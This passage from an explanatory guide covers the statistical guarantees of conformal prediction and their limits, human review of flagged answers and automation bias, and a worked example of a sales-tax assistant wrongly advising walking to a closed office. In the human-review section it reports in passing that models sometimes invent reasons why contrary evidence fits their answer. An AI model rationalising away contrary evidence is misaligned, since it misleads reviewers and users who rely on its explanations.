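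Conformal prediction can turn a confidence score into a guarantee. The company takes n questions with known answers and gives each right answer a score that is higher the less likely the model considers it. It sorts these scores and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a cut-off. For a new question, the product returns every candidate answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. The guarantee is:

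P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th score. The right answer to a new question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the first 90 at least 90% of the time.

This argument works only if the new question comes from the same source as the 99, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. An out-of-domain question violates it. If Δ is the total variation distance between the two sources, the guarantee weakens to 1 − α − Δ, which is useless for questions wholly unlike the originals.

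The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If a tenth of the questions have an unstated constraint, a product could include the right answer for only 45% of those and 95% of the rest, and still reach 90% overall.

Finally, the guarantee covers the set of answers, which may contain several. Suppose the product answers only when the set contains one answer, and this happens for half the questions. The misses, which make up 10% of all questions, could all fall in that half, so up to 20% of the answers users see could be wrong.

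### Human review

Companies often send withheld answers to a person, who can bring in facts that the model ignored. But reviewers can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. A fluent explanation can make this bias worse, and models sometimes invent reasons why contrary evidence fits their answer.

Reviewers can also fall for the same misleading cue. Many people did on the car-wash question, and most of the physicians did on a fifth of the medical questions designed so that inflexible reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

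Reviewers also see only the answers the detector flags. In the earlier out-of-domain example, a good detector flagged 320 of 400 wrong answers. If reviewers corrected three quarters of those, they would miss 80, and the 80 unflagged errors would also remain. That leaves 160 errors, which is far fewer than 400 but still too many for tax advice.

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping in answers it knows to be wrong. It can also have them write their own answer before they see the model's, which takes longer but makes them less likely to adopt the model's reasoning. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers shows what the detector misses, though usually too late to help the user who asked.

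### One question, from prompt to reviewer

Suppose someone writes to the sales-tax assistant, a small fine-tuned model: "It's Sunday, and my return has to reach the tax office today. The office is 200 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" The office is closed, but it accepts returns online until midnight. The assistant recommends walking in four runs out of five and mentions the online form in the other.

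Its prompt asks for the goal first, so the model writes that the return has to get to the office. Walking achieves that goal as stated, as it did in the replies to Jo that treated the task as getting the person there rather than the car. A longer chain of thought might bring up the opening hours, unless fine-tuning on finished answers has taught the model to skip its reasoning.

The company then tries a majority vote over five samples. Each sample has a 20% chance of being right, so the vote is right only about 6% of the time. A solver does no better. The model gives it two travel times but no opening hours, so it proves only that walking is quicker once parking is included.

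The words "return" and "tax office" also make the question look familiar, so the scope filter accepts it and the router doesn't pass it to a stronger model. Four of the five answers match, which is enough agreement for the system to answer rather than abstain. The company set its conformal cut-off with ordinary tax questions, so the guarantee doesn't apply here. No reviewer sees the answer because nothing has flagged it.

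A program that looks up opening hours whenever a user mentions a deadline would have caught the error, but only if someone at the company had foreseen the problem. If an audit later finds the reply, the company can add such a program and put the question in its test set. It should also add a version that takes place on a Tuesday during opening hours, when walking is the right answer, to check that the fix doesn't cause false warnings that the office is closed.
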